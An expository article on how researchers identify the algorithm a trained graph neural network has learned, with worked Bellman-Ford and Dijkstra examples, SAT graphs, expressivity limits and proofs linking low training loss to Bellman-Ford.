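# How researchers identify the algorithm a graph neural network has learned

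## Message passing and the idea of a learned algorithm

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, which can represent a road map, a molecule, or a logical formula. It computes in rounds, and in each round it updates a list of numbers stored for every node, using information from the nodes linked to it. Many textbook graph algorithms also run in rounds like this, so a researcher can check whether the numbers inside a trained network match the steps of a known algorithm. The aim is to identify the network's learned algorithm, the step-by-step procedure it carries out internally, as distinct from the input-output function it fits.

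Someone who knows that procedure can predict which unseen inputs, such as much larger graphs, the network will fail on. People may also learn from the network. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, which presents tasks built from 30 textbook algorithms, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) speculate about networks that combine known algorithms in new ways or discover new ones.

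### The message-passing update

A graph consists of nodes and edges, with each edge linking two nodes. An edge may have a weight, which is a number such as the length of a road. It may also have a direction, though every edge in the examples below runs both ways. The neighbours of a node *v*, written *N(v)*, are the nodes that share an edge with it. The network stores a vector of numbers, the node state $h_v$, for each node *v*. At the start, the state contains only the input information about the node, such as whether it is the starting point of a route.

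The usual formula for the update goes back to Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*. They wanted to predict the properties of small molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and they noticed that at least eight existing designs fitted one scheme, which they named message passing. In slightly generalised form it reads:

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(t)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(t)},\, h_u^{(t)},\, w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

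The superscript *t* counts the rounds, and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between *u* and *v*. The message function *M* takes the states of *v* and a neighbour *u*, together with the edge weight, and returns a vector, the message from *u* to *v*. The aggregation ⊕ combines all the messages arriving at *v* into one vector. Gilmer and colleagues used a sum, and later networks also use the mean, the maximum or the minimum. The update function *U* takes the old state of *v* and the combined messages and returns the new state. *M* and *U* are usually small neural networks whose weights come from training, while the designer picks the aggregation beforehand. After the last round, a readout function turns the states into an answer, either one per node or one for the whole graph.

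Nodes in a graph have no natural order, and one node may have two neighbours while another has two hundred. The aggregation must therefore accept any number of messages and give the same result whatever their order. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) states both requirements in its general framework. The network also uses the same *M* and *U* for every node and edge, so a network trained on graphs of 20 nodes can run unchanged on a graph of 100 nodes, though this doesn't guarantee that its answer will be right.

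Information travels one edge per round. After *m* rounds, a node's state can depend only on nodes and edges at most *m* hops away, unless the designer adds a shortcut such as a vector shared by the whole graph. Researchers can use this limit to rule out some algorithms without inspecting the network's internals.

### Layers, iterations, and the parts around them

The formula allows *M* and *U* either to change from round to round or to stay the same. In some networks, each round is a layer with its own functions and weights. In others, each round is an iteration of the same update. Gilmer and colleagues call this reuse weight tying and used it in all their experiments.

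A network with two separate layers performs exactly two rounds, and its second layer may do something quite unlike its first, whereas a reused update can run for any number of rounds. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained NeuroSAT, a network for logical formulas, with 26 iterations per formula and later ran it for hundreds and even thousands. If a researcher works out what a reused update does to any state, the finding holds for every iteration, although the states may look very different early and late in a run.

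Most networks trained on algorithmic tasks have an encoder that turns the input into node states, a processor that does the message passing, and a decoder that turns the states into an answer. *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* (2024) describes this encode-process-decode design as the de facto choice in the field.

Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, built a network of this kind with 32 numbers in each node state. At every step, the encoder combines a node's current input with its previous state, the processor passes messages once, and the decoder produces an output. Parts of that output become input to the next step, and a small extra component determines when to stop. The encoder and decoder are linear, meaning they only form weighted sums, so the processor does most of the computing. This helps an investigator because anything a linear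 decoder reads out must already be nearly computed in the node state.

If the network keeps track of a distance or a truth value, the state may encode it in one of its 32 numbers, in a weighted sum of several, or in some more complicated way.

### Shortest paths by hand

An example graph has four nodes, *s*, *a*, *b* and *c*, and four edges: *s–a* with weight 4, *s–b* with weight 1, *b–a* with weight 2 and *a–c* with weight 3. The task is to find the length of the shortest path from the source *s* to every other node.

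The Bellman-Ford algorithm keeps one number per node, the length of the best path found so far. The source starts at 0. The other nodes should start at infinity, but a network needs an ordinary number, and He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, a study of the inner workings of networks trained on such tasks, use 1000. In each iteration all nodes update at once by the rule

$$d_v^{(t+1)} = \min\Big(d_v^{(t)},\ \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u^{(t)} + w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

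Each node adds each neighbour's value to the weight of the edge between them. Its new value is the minimum of these sums and its current value.

In the first iteration, the candidate values for *a* are its current 1000, 0 + 4 through *s*, 1000 + 2 through *b* and 1000 + 3 through *c*. The smallest is 4, so *a* becomes 4. Node *b* becomes 0 + 1 = 1. Node *c* stays at 1000 because its only neighbour, *a*, was still at 1000 when the iteration began. In the second iteration, *a* drops from 4 to 3 because the path through *b* has length 1 + 2 = 3. In the same iteration, *c* is updated using the old value of *a* and becomes 4 + 3 = 7. In the third iteration, *c* is updated using the new value of *a* and becomes 3 + 3 = 6. A fourth iteration changes nothing.

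The temporary value of 7 for *c* is correct at that stage. After *k* iterations, Bellman-Ford has found the shortest distances over paths of at most *k* edges, and the shortest path from *s* to *c* with at most two edges has a total weight of 7. The path with a total weight of 6 has three edges. A two-layer message-passing network could not find that path either, whatever its parameters, because after two rounds the state of *c* cannot depend on the weight of the edge *s–b*.

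Each node's candidates need to include its own current value. Otherwise, *s* would change from 0 to 1001, the smallest candidate from its neighbours, in the first iteration. In the second, *b* would change from its correct value of 1 to 6, the length of the path through *a*. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) prevent this differently, by counting every node as its own neighbour at a distance of zero.

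Bellman-Ford fits the message-passing formula almost exactly. The message is the neighbour's value plus the edge weight, the aggregation is the minimum, and the update keeps the smaller of the node's old value and the combined messages. Robinson (2023), in *CS224W*, a Stanford lecture course on machine learning with graphs, compares the two and shows that both loop over rounds and, within each round, over nodes. If the designer chooses the minimum as the aggregation, the learned functions need only be linear. Researchers use the term "algorithmic alignment" for such a fit between a network's design and an algorithm. A good fit makes Bellman-Ford a natural candidate, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network runs it.

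Dijkstra's algorithm solves the same task one node at a time. At each step it picks the unfinished node with the smallest number, marks that number as final, and checks whether a path through the node would lower its neighbours' numbers. On the four-node graph it finishes *s* first, which gives *a* the value 4 and *b* the value 1. It then finishes *b*, and *a* drops to 3. It finishes *a* next and only then checks the edge to *c*, so *c* goes straight from 1000 to 6.

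| Step | Bellman-Ford (*s, a, b, c*) | Dijkstra (*s, a, b, c*) | Node that Dijkstra finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 0, 1000, 1000, 1000 | none |
| 1 | 0, 4, 1, 1000 | 0, 4, 1, 1000 | *s* |
| 2 | 0, 3, 1, **7** | 0, 3, 1, **1000** | *b* |
| 3 | 0, 3, 1, 6 | 0, 3, 1, 6 | *a* |
| 4 | 0, 3, 1, 6 | 0, 3, 1, 6 | *c* |

A trace is the sequence of intermediate values that an algorithm or a network passes through on one input. Here the two algorithms give the same answers, and their traces differ only in that *c* holds 7 after the second step of Bellman-Ford but never under Dijkstra. A researcher who looked only at the final distances, or who followed only *a* and *b*, could not distinguish the two algorithms. Researchers therefore inspect the states after each layer or iteration, and they need inputs on which the candidate algorithms behave differently.

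The number used in place of infinity can also affect whether the two algorithms can be told apart. In their 2019 experiments, Veličković and colleagues used the length of the longest shortest path in the graph plus one, which is 7 for the four-node graph. The values at node *c* would then be 7, 7, 7, 6 under either algorithm, and the one entry that distinguished them would no longer differ. Nerem and colleagues instead require a number larger than the sum of all edge weights, which here means any number above 10.

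The CLRS benchmark contains Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra as separate tasks. Each example may include the algorithm's intermediate values as well as its input and output, and a network can train on all of these. *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* describes the aim as following the algorithm's trajectory, not merely fitting its inputs to its outputs. Training on intermediate values specifies in advance which algorithm the network is meant to learn, whereas a network trained only on final answers could learn Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra or a procedure that has no name.

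The two algorithms are not equally likely, however. *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (Engelmayer, 2023) argues that these networks are parallel processors and that teaching them sequential algorithms makes much of their computation redundant. Dijkstra's algorithm finishes one node per step, while a message-passing round updates every node, even those that don't need it. Dijkstra's algorithm must also find the smallest number among all unfinished nodes, which may be far apart, and messages travel only one edge per round. Bellman-Ford is therefore the better first guess, but it remains a guess until someone examines the network's states.

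Breadth-first search, a simpler algorithm, finds which nodes can be reached from *s*. It stores one bit per node, initially 1 for *s* and 0 for the rest. In each iteration, a node's bit becomes 1 if any neighbour's bit is 1, and then stays 1. In the example, the bits for *a* and *b* become 1 in the first iteration, and the bit for *c* in the second. Their Bellman-Ford distances fall below 1000 in the same iterations, so a network that computes distances could use them to determine reachability without running a separate search.

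### Right answers, matching states, and values in use

"The network has learned Bellman-Ford" can mean several things, and the evidence that supports one of them may do little for another.

In the weakest sense, a network has learned an algorithm if it gives the right outputs. It returns 0, 3, 1 and 6 on the four-node graph and correct distances on every other graph tested. To test this, a researcher needs only a set of graphs with known answers. Out-of-distribution tests are more demanding and use inputs unlike the training data, typically much larger graphs. In the benchmark paper, Veličković and colleagues treat performance on larger instances and corner cases as a sign of how far a model has learned the algorithm and how far it has overfitted to statistics of the training data.

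High accuracy on larger graphs can be a misleading sign that a network has learned the intended algorithm. He and colleagues trained a two-layer network to compute distances and reachability together on a few graphs of at most six nodes, then tested it on hundreds of graphs, some with as many as 200 nodes, where its accuracy on reachability was 1.00. When they examined the weights, they found that the network was deriving reachability from distance instead of running breadth-first search. It multiplied its internal value for the distance by −0.2927 and added 2.6463, so that nearby nodes came out as reachable and distant ones as unreachable, with the switch at an internal value of about 9. A node within two steps of the source but joined to it by heavy enough edges would be wrongly classified as unreachable, and testing on the large graphs did not reveal this flaw.

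On a stronger reading, the network's states contain the algorithm's intermediate values. A researcher should then be able to recover the number 7 from the state of *c* after the second round. Correct final answers do not guarantee this, and 2019 experiments by Veličković and colleagues give a measure of how much a network's accuracy on final answers can differ from its accuracy on intermediate steps. Their networks had to predict each node's predecessor, the neighbour through which the best path arrives. After training the networks on graphs of 20 nodes, the researchers scored the predictions at the last step and also averaged over all steps.

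A network with maximum aggregation that was trained on the intermediate steps scored 96.84% at the last step and 97.13% on average across steps. A version trained directly on the predecessors, without intermediate outputs, scored 95.56% at the last step but averaged only 78.97%. On graphs of 100 nodes, the last-step scores differed more, with 88.79% for the first network and 78.84% for the second. The second network's low average shows that its step-by-step outputs departed from the algorithm far more often than its final answers did. Its states may still have contained the Bellman-Ford distances, since it was not trained to report intermediate results.

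The strongest reading is that the network's computation uses those values as the algorithm does. Each node's state has 32 numbers, so it can contain some that no later round uses. A distance so far is also bound to resemble other quantities that a different procedure might keep, such as the final distance or the number of hops from the source. Finding the 4 in the state of *a* after the first round therefore doesn't show whether the network uses it to compute the next value for *c*.

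To test whether a network relies on a value found in its states, a researcher has to change that value. Suppose the 4 at *a* is overwritten with a 2 after the first iteration of Bellman-Ford. In the second iteration *c* becomes 2 + 3 = 5, and since *a* keeps its 2 as the best candidate, *c* ends at 5 instead of 6. If a trained network runs Bellman-Ford, the corresponding change to its states should change its output to 5 as well. If the output stays at 6, the network did not rely on the number the researcher changed, even if that number matched the algorithm's value exactly. Changing an internal value or connection and measuring the effect on the output is called an intervention. It takes more work than reading the states, because the researcher must know where the value is stored in the vector and how to alter it without disturbing the rest.

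Knowing which algorithm a network has learned can give a reason to expect it to work on graphs larger than any tested, which output tests cannot do. Nerem and colleagues point out that when the test graphs are larger than every training graph, the two sets do not overlap, and the usual statistical theory of generalisation no longer applies. Good scores on graphs of 200 nodes are then weak evidence about performance on graphs of 20,000. A network that performs the Bellman-Ford update exactly in every round inherits the algorithm's guarantee of working on graphs of every size. In practice the network will only approximate the update, and small errors in each round may grow over a long run.

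### Satisfiability as a graph

Shortest-path problems have well-known algorithms whose traces are easy to write down. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is a harder case. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as $x_1$ or $\neg x_1$. A clause is a set of literals, at least one of which must be true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and any logical formula can be converted to this form without changing whether it is satisfiable.

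Selsam and colleagues illustrate their network on a formula with two clauses:

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\neg x_1 \lor x_2)$$

Setting $x_2$ to true satisfies both clauses, whatever the value of $x_1$. If $x_2$ is false, the first clause is satisfied only when $x_1$ is true, and the second only when $x_1$ is false. Adding a third clause, $\neg x_2$, therefore makes the formula unsatisfiable.

To give such a formula to a message-passing network, researchers represent it as a graph with a node for each literal (here $x_1$, $\neg x_1$, $x_2$ and $\neg x_2$) and a node for each of the two clauses. An edge joins each literal to every clause in which it appears, making four edges here, and a separate kind of link joins each literal to its negation. In each iteration, every clause first sums the messages from its literals and updates its state. Each literal then sums the messages from its clauses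 and uses that sum, along with the state of its negation, to update its own state.

All literals start with the same vector and all clauses start with another, so the network can distinguish one literal from another, or one clause from another, only by its place in the graph. Literal $x_2$ has edges to both clauses and $\neg x_2$ has none, so their states differ after the first iteration. Swapping $x_1$ with $\neg x_1$ and the two clauses with each other leaves the graph unchanged, so the states of $x_1$ and $\neg x_1$ remain identical however long the network runs. This does no harm here, since either value of $x_1$ works, but it means the network cannot carry out a procedure that starts by picking a value for $x_1$ and then looks for contradictions, because nothing in the states favors one value over the other.

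Modern SAT solvers mostly work by this kind of search, trying values and going back when they fail. NeuroSAT's training data labeled each formula with a single bit for whether a solution exists, and did not include the steps of any solver. Researchers therefore have no intended sequence of steps to compare its states with, and must first come up with candidate algorithms to identify the one it learned.

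## What theory says about which algorithms these networks can and must learn

A network's design limits which algorithms it can learn. Some cannot be implemented with any weights, and among those that can, some take far more training examples to learn than others. There is also a proof that a network of a certain design must run the Bellman-Ford algorithm if its training loss is low enough.

### Why some algorithms are easier to learn than others

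In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) asked why ordinary feedforward networks, which take all their input numbers at once in a fixed order, often do much worse on new data than message-passing networks, even though they can represent any function that a message-passing network can for inputs up to a given size. In one experiment, networks received a list of 25 treasures and had to calculate the difference in value between the most and the least valuable. A feedforward network fitted the training examples perfectly but got only 9% of the test examples right. A network that applies one small module to each treasure and sums the results got 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value beforehand, the feedforward network got every test example right, since it then only had to subtract one fixed input from another.

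Algorithmic alignment is their explanation. They treat a network as an arrangement of *n* modules, each a small feedforward network, and look for simple functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ that would make the whole network carry out the algorithm if they took the modules' places. The sample complexity $C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$ is the smallest number of random examples from which a module can learn $f_i$ with an error below ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The alignment is good if

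$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$$

is small, which means that even the hardest step is easy to learn.

A message-passing network has the same loops as Bellman-Ford, so its modules need to learn only one update, whereas a feedforward network has to learn the loops too. Xu and colleagues derived bounds on the number of examples needed to learn a simple function, the sum of squared differences over all pairs of ℓ objects. The bound is larger for the feedforward network by a factor of order ℓ², because that network has to learn the same squared difference separately for every pair.

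The aggregation determines how much of the update is left to learn. He and colleagues point out that with minimum aggregation, the network only has to learn a simple inner function, the sum $d_u + w_{uv}$. With sum aggregation, the modules would have to build a minimum out of sums, for instance using exponentials and a logarithm. This difference matters most outside the range of the training data. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, typically extrapolated linearly beyond that range. Linear extrapolation is correct for $d_u + w_{uv}$ at any distance, but wrong for an exponential. In 2019, Veličković and colleagues favoured the maximum for the related reason that graph algorithms usually make discrete choices among neighbours.

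Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment lowers the number of examples needed, but their proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the modules are trained one at a time with the correct intermediate values as labels, that small changes in the training data change a learned module only slightly, and that no module magnifies errors in its input by more than a constant factor. Jegelka's survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also describes the result for whole networks as holding in a simplified setting. For networks trained only on final answers, the evidence comes from experiments.

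One of those was a shortest-path problem in the form of a game. A player has to defeat a given monster at the lowest total cost and may defeat weaker ones on the way. The cost of a move is the distance times the difference in combat level, a rule the network had to learn. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 games raised accuracy by 23% for a message-passing network with four iterations and by 0.2% for the network that only sums over separate objects.

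The best paths had between three and seven steps, all equally common, so four iterations of plain Bellman-Ford would be sure to find the best path in only two out of five games. Yet the network with four iterations scored 94%, against 95% for one with seven. Xu and colleagues suggest that the four-iteration network aligns with a different algorithm, which searches forwards from the start and backwards from the target simultaneously, then picks the best meeting point. This search needs half the iterations and fits message passing just as well. The accuracy figures are the only evidence for it, but they do show that the obvious candidate can be wrong even when it aligns well with the network.

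Bellman-Ford uses dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a problem from the solutions to smaller problems of the same type. Dudzik and Veličković (2022) also compared message passing with dynamic programming in general, so a given task may have many well-aligned candidate algorithms.

### What message passing cannot tell apart

Other algorithms are impossible, and a procedure known as colour refinement, or the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, marks the boundary. Rosenbluth and Grohe (2026), in *Repetition Makes Perfect*, define it as follows. Every node starts with a colour $\chi_v$ that stands for its input features. In each round, its new colour consists of its old colour together with the colours of its neighbours, counting repeats:

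$$\chi_v^{(t+1)} = \Big(\chi_v^{(t)},\ \{\!\{\chi_u^{(t)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\Big)$$

The double braces mean that order doesn't matter but repeats do. A message-passing network computes each new state from the same information and may lose some of it in the aggregation. After *t* rounds, two nodes with the same colour therefore have the same state, whatever the weights.

A ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles illustrate the limit. If all nodes start with the same features, every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours of its own colour in every round. All twelve nodes always share one colour, so no message-passing network can distinguish the two graphs. Such a network therefore cannot decide in general whether a graph is connected or contains a triangle. The literals $x_1$ and $\neg x_1$ in the small formula above had identical states for the same reason.

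Marking one node as the source makes the two graphs distinguishable. On the ring, the source affects every other node within three rounds, while on the triangles it never affects the three nodes in the other triangle. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* that no message-passing network can approximate shortest-path costs to arbitrary accuracy without such a mark. Even with a mark, these networks cannot do so for the cost of a minimum spanning tree, the lowest-cost set of edges that connects all nodes. In shortest-path tests on random graphs with 64 nodes, a network's error was 0.97 without the mark and 0.0035 with it.

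### What recurrent networks can express

A network with a fixed number of layers can't compute everything that colour refinement permits. For some functions, each graph size may have a suitable network even though no single network works for all sizes. Rosenbluth and Grohe proved that repeatedly applying a single layer with sum aggregation and ReLU units removes this limitation. Such a network can compute any computable function that gives the same result for any two nodes with the same colours in graphs of the same size. It needs at most polynomially more time and memory than an ordinary algorithm for the same function.

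The theorem requires each node's input to include the number of nodes in the graph and the length of the longest feature. The number of iterations must depend on the input, with one component of the state signalling that the computation is finished. The weights are rational numbers of finite precision, but the states hold fractions whose digits encode bit strings, and these can get longer as the graph grows. Ordinary hardware stores only a fixed number of digits. Rosenbluth and Grohe describe an earlier recurrent design with that restriction as strictly weaker than theirs. If nodes also start with random values, recurrent networks can express every graph algorithm on connected graphs, with high probability.

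Part of the proof shows that the theorem does little to narrow the search for a learned algorithm. A node can collect its complete colour in compressed form, reconstruct from it a graph in which some node has that same colour, and then run the desired algorithm on the reconstruction. Some recurrent network could therefore run Dijkstra's algorithm inside every node, even though that algorithm fits message passing badly. The theorem's graphs have no edge weights, but an extra node in the middle of each edge can carry the weight. Nobody expects ordinary training to find the network parameters for this, but expressivity alone does not rule them out.

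### A proof that low loss means Bellman-Ford

Nerem and colleagues asked what a network must be doing if it has reached a low training loss. Their simplest case has one layer and five parameters, *p*, *q*, *r*, *b* and *b′*:

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(r \min_{u \in N(v)} \sigma(p\,x_u + q\,w_{uv} + b) + b'\Big)$$

Here σ is the ReLU function and $x_u$ is the current distance at *u*. The training set is eight paths with one or two edges. On four of them, the correct output at the far node is the weight of the edge, which differs from path to path. The formula is piecewise linear, and at least two of these four examples must lie on the same sloping piece. Two points determine a line, so *rq* must be 1 and *rb* + *b′* must be 0. The other four paths force *rp* to be 1 in the same way. With these values, the formula is a Bellman-Ford step on every graph. If the errors on the eight paths are below ε/20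 rather than zero, the output on any graph is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct value, plus or minus ε.

The main theorem covers much larger networks, with *L* layers, that learn *K* steps of Bellman-Ford, where *L* is at least *K*. The aggregation takes the minimum of each component, and the message and update functions are feedforward networks with *m* ReLU layers of any width. Edge weights must be nonnegative, and a number larger than their sum stands for infinity, as is usual.

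The training set may contain any number of graphs labelled with the values after *K* further Bellman-Ford steps, provided it includes a few particular ones:

- a single edge of weight 1
- a path with two edges, of weights 1 and 0, on which Bellman-Ford has already run one step
- a ladder of 2*K* + 2 nodes, described below
- paths of *K* + 1 edges, also one step in, on which the first edge has each weight from 0 to 2*K*, one later edge has weight 0 or 2*K* + 1, and the rest have weight 0.

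For two steps of Bellman-Ford, the last item comes to ten paths for each position of the later edge.

The loss is the average absolute error over the *R* reachable nodes in the training set, plus a sparsity penalty, which is a constant η times the number of parameters that are not zero. Suppose training brings the loss to within ε of its lowest possible value, with

$$0 < \epsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2R(mL + mK + K)}.$$

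Then on every node of every permitted graph, whatever its size, the output $h_v$ satisfies

$$(1 - R\epsilon)\, x_v^{(K)} \le h_v \le (1 + R\epsilon)\, x_v^{(K)},$$

where $x_v^{(K)}$ is the value that Bellman-Ford gives after *K* steps. (The bounds inside the proof have 2*R*ε where the theorem has *R*ε, a difference that doesn't affect how the argument works.)

The proof starts with weights that carry out *K* steps perfectly using *mL* + *mK* + *K* non-zero parameters, so the lowest possible loss is at most η times that number. For two steps, two layers and two-layer feedforward networks, the number is ten, the same size as the circuit He and colleagues later isolated in a network trained by this recipe.

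The next step shows that fewer non-zero weights are not enough. On the single edge, the correct outputs are 0 and 1. If the update function in any layer ignored its input, the two end nodes would have equal states from then on and therefore equal outputs. Each of the *L* update functions thus needs at least one non-zero weight in each of its *m* layers, or *mL* in total.

The rest of the count comes from the ladder, which has two rows of nodes, $v_0, \dots, v_K$ and $u_0, \dots, u_K$. Edges along each row have weight 0, and diagonal edges between neighbouring columns have weight 1. The source is $v_0$, so the correct answers at the far end are 0 for $v_K$ and 1 for $u_K$. Two nodes in the same column have the same neighbours in the adjacent columns and the same set of edge weights, but the weights are matched to different neighbours. A layer can therefore tell the two nodes apart only if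 its messages depend on the neighbour's state and the edge weight together. Each such layer extends the distinction by one column, so the network needs *K* of them, each with at least *m* + 1 non-zero weights in its message function.

A network missing even one of these weights has an average error of at least 1/*R*, more than twice the total penalty for the Bellman-Ford solution. Each extra non-zero weight adds η to the penalty, which is more than ε. So a network within ε of the minimum has exactly *mL* + *mK* + *K* non-zero parameters, arranged in the pattern above.

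With so few weights, each node state has at most one non-zero component, and the whole network reduces to *K* updates of the form

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, w_{uv}\big).$$

The proof then uses the long paths in the training set to find the numbers $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$. If two paths differ only in the weight of one edge, their correct answers differ by the same amount, so the network's outputs must differ by nearly that amount. On some paths the minimum may come from a node other than the previous one on the path, which would invalidate the comparison. For each value of the later edge's weight, this can happen for at most *K* of the 2*K* + 1 possible first weights, so at least one first weight works for both values. The comparisons show that the product of all the $\mu_k$ is close to 1, and that $\nu_k$ times the product of $\mu_k, \dots, \mu_K$ is also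 close to 1 for each *k*. An induction over the steps then bounds the error on an arbitrary graph.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise a count of non-zero parameters, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values in their experiments. They trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden units on two steps of Bellman-Ford, with and without the penalty. On 200 test graphs, some with as many as 200 nodes, the error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They then measured the relative error on larger sparse random graphs, running each network once to compute two steps and three times in a row to compute six.

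| Network and run | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, two steps | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| No penalty, six steps | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Penalty, two steps | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Penalty, six steps | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

In a single run, the network without a penalty has an error of about 2% and could be mistaken for one that has learned the algorithm. Running it three times multiplies its error by three to five, while the error of the penalised network hardly changes. Repeated runs revealed a flaw that larger graphs alone did not.

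### Which algorithms networks can learn from small instances

Wittig and colleagues extended this kind of guarantee beyond Bellman-Ford, in a framework with three main requirements. First, distance between inputs must be defined so that, for any radius, one can choose a finite set of inputs and every possible input, including arbitrarily large graphs, lies within that radius of some member of the set. Second, each network in the class must be Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs, and an upper bound $B_\theta$ on that constant must be computable from the weights. Third, the algorithm's output must also be Lipschitz, and networks whose bounds stay below a fixed number $B^*$ must be able to approximate it as closely as desired.

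Training then minimises the average error plus the penalty $\eta \max(0, B_\theta - B^*)$. If the training set is one of those finite sets, with a small enough radius, and the loss is low enough, the network is accurate on every input. This is because any new input is close to some training input, on which the network's output is nearly correct. Between the two inputs, the network's output changes little because of the penalty, and the correct answer changes little because the algorithm's output is Lipschitz.

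Message-passing networks with mean, minimum, maximum or normalised-sum aggregation meet the first two requirements. The framework covers algorithms including a fixed number of Bellman-Ford steps and PageRank, which scores each node by the scores of its neighbours. PageRank is a favourable case because stopping after *K* rounds leaves an error of at most $\xi^K$, where the damping factor ξ is below 1. With ξ = 0.85, thirty rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size. The framework also covers the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit, because it can be recast as a shortest-path problem. For knapsack, the guarantee extends to arbitrarily large weight limits but only to a bounded number of items.

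Plain sum aggregation fails the first requirement because it lets a single layer count a node's neighbours. On graphs where every node is linked to every other, that count grows without limit as the graphs get larger, so no finite training set comes close to all of these graphs. This doesn't prove that such networks cannot learn, because the framework's conditions are only sufficient, although Wittig and colleagues' abstract on the ICML conference page calls them necessary.

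For Bellman-Ford, they also improved on the earlier theorem. Their training set has only *K* + 1 paths, and their penalty is a weighted sum of absolute values, which gradient descent can handle. If the loss is within ε < 1/2 of its minimum, the error at each node is at most $\epsilon(x^{(K)} + 1)$. But the network must have exactly *K* layers and aggregate a single number per node, and both the penalty strength and the training set's edge weights grow exponentially with *K*.

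Wittig and colleagues' general theorem bounds the error of the final output, so a network could satisfy it without following the intended algorithm. But Nerem and colleagues' Bellman-Ford proof shows that the network's internal states hold the Bellman-Ford values, up to a scale factor, after each message-passing step.

### From the theorems to a trained network

Because of that scale factor, a researcher who looks for exact distances in the states may miss them. On the four-node graph from the previous section, two steps of Bellman-Ford give 0, 3, 1 and 7 for *s*, *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose the first layer multiplies its results by 5, so its states are 0, 20, 5 and 5000 instead of 0, 4, 1 and 1000. The second layer then multiplies each edge weight by 5 before adding it and divides the minimum by 5. At *a* the candidates are 20, 0 + 20 and 5 + 10, and the smallest, divided by 5, is 3. At *c*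 they are 5000 and 20 + 15, which gives 7. The outputs are unchanged, and any positive factor would give the same result.

In the experiment by Nerem and colleagues, the trained network's first layer multiplied both the distance and the edge weight by a positive number, and its second layer divided the incoming state by the same number. A network that reuses one update can get the same effect if its encoder multiplies and its decoder divides. Where layers pass on weighted sums without a ReLU at the end, one layer can also mix the numbers in a state in any reversible way, and the next can undo the mixing. Researchers cannot tell from the outputs which of these versions a network contains. All of them run Bellman-Ford and differ only in how they represent the numbers, whereas the two-way search suggested for the monster game is a different algorithm.

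The guarantees also require a loss that training may not reach. For the ten-parameter case with 100 reachable training nodes, η must be below 0.0005, and the loss must be even closer than that to its minimum. Nerem and colleagues report that their penalised network satisfied the theorem's conditions, so the conclusion holds for that network. Wittig and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee gradient descent will find suitable weights. Their general theorem also doesn't specify which training graphs to use, and finding them may take a lot of computation.

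Even when every condition holds, the theorem covers only *K* steps. A two-layer network that satisfies the theorem returns 7 for node *c*, and on a long road network it will be wrong about most distances unless someone runs it repeatedly. The proof also applies only to networks trained just on distances, so it doesn't rule out the reachability shortcut that He and colleagues found in a network trained on both tasks.

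These theorems do not cover most of the networks that researchers want to understand. The 2019 networks of Veličković and colleagues predicted predecessors and did best with maximum aggregation, so the Bellman-Ford theorems do not apply to them. Nor do they apply to NeuroSAT, which sums its messages and learned from one bit per formula. For such networks, colour refinement rules out some algorithms and alignment suggests others, but researchers can only determine which one a network learned by examining its weights and states.

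## Why weights, attention maps and important subgraphs do not reveal the algorithm

A researcher with full access to a trained network can inspect every weight and every number in its node states, but can rarely read the learned algorithm from them. Explanation methods mark the nodes and edges of an input graph on which an output depends, and networks with attention compute a visible weight for every pair of nodes that exchange a message. These important subgraphs and attention weights show where information came from, but not what the network computed from it.

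### Many values and no fixed places

A unit is one of the numbers that a network computes for each node, such as one of the 32 entries in a state. A unit in an ordinary feedforward network has one value per input, whereas a unit in a message-passing network has one value per node per round. A formula with 40 variables has 80 literals, so over 26 iterations of NeuroSAT a single unit of the literal states takes 80 × 26 = 2,080 values. Any explanation of what the unit represents has to fit all of them. Averaging leaves fewer values to explain but can hide the pattern. For example, a unit that is 1 at every true literal and −1 at every false one averages to 0. Averaging a connection's scores over all nodes, as He and colleagues do, can hide patterns in the same way.

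Researchers who study image or language networks can refer to fixed positions in the input, such as the top left corner or the first word. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) gives the lack of such a fixed coordinate system as one reason why graph networks are unusually hard to interpret. Node 3 in one graph does not correspond to node 3 in another, and renumbering a graph's nodes only rearranges their states. Researchers therefore have to define a node's role in an algorithm by its relation to other nodes, for instance as "two steps from the source", rather than by its number.

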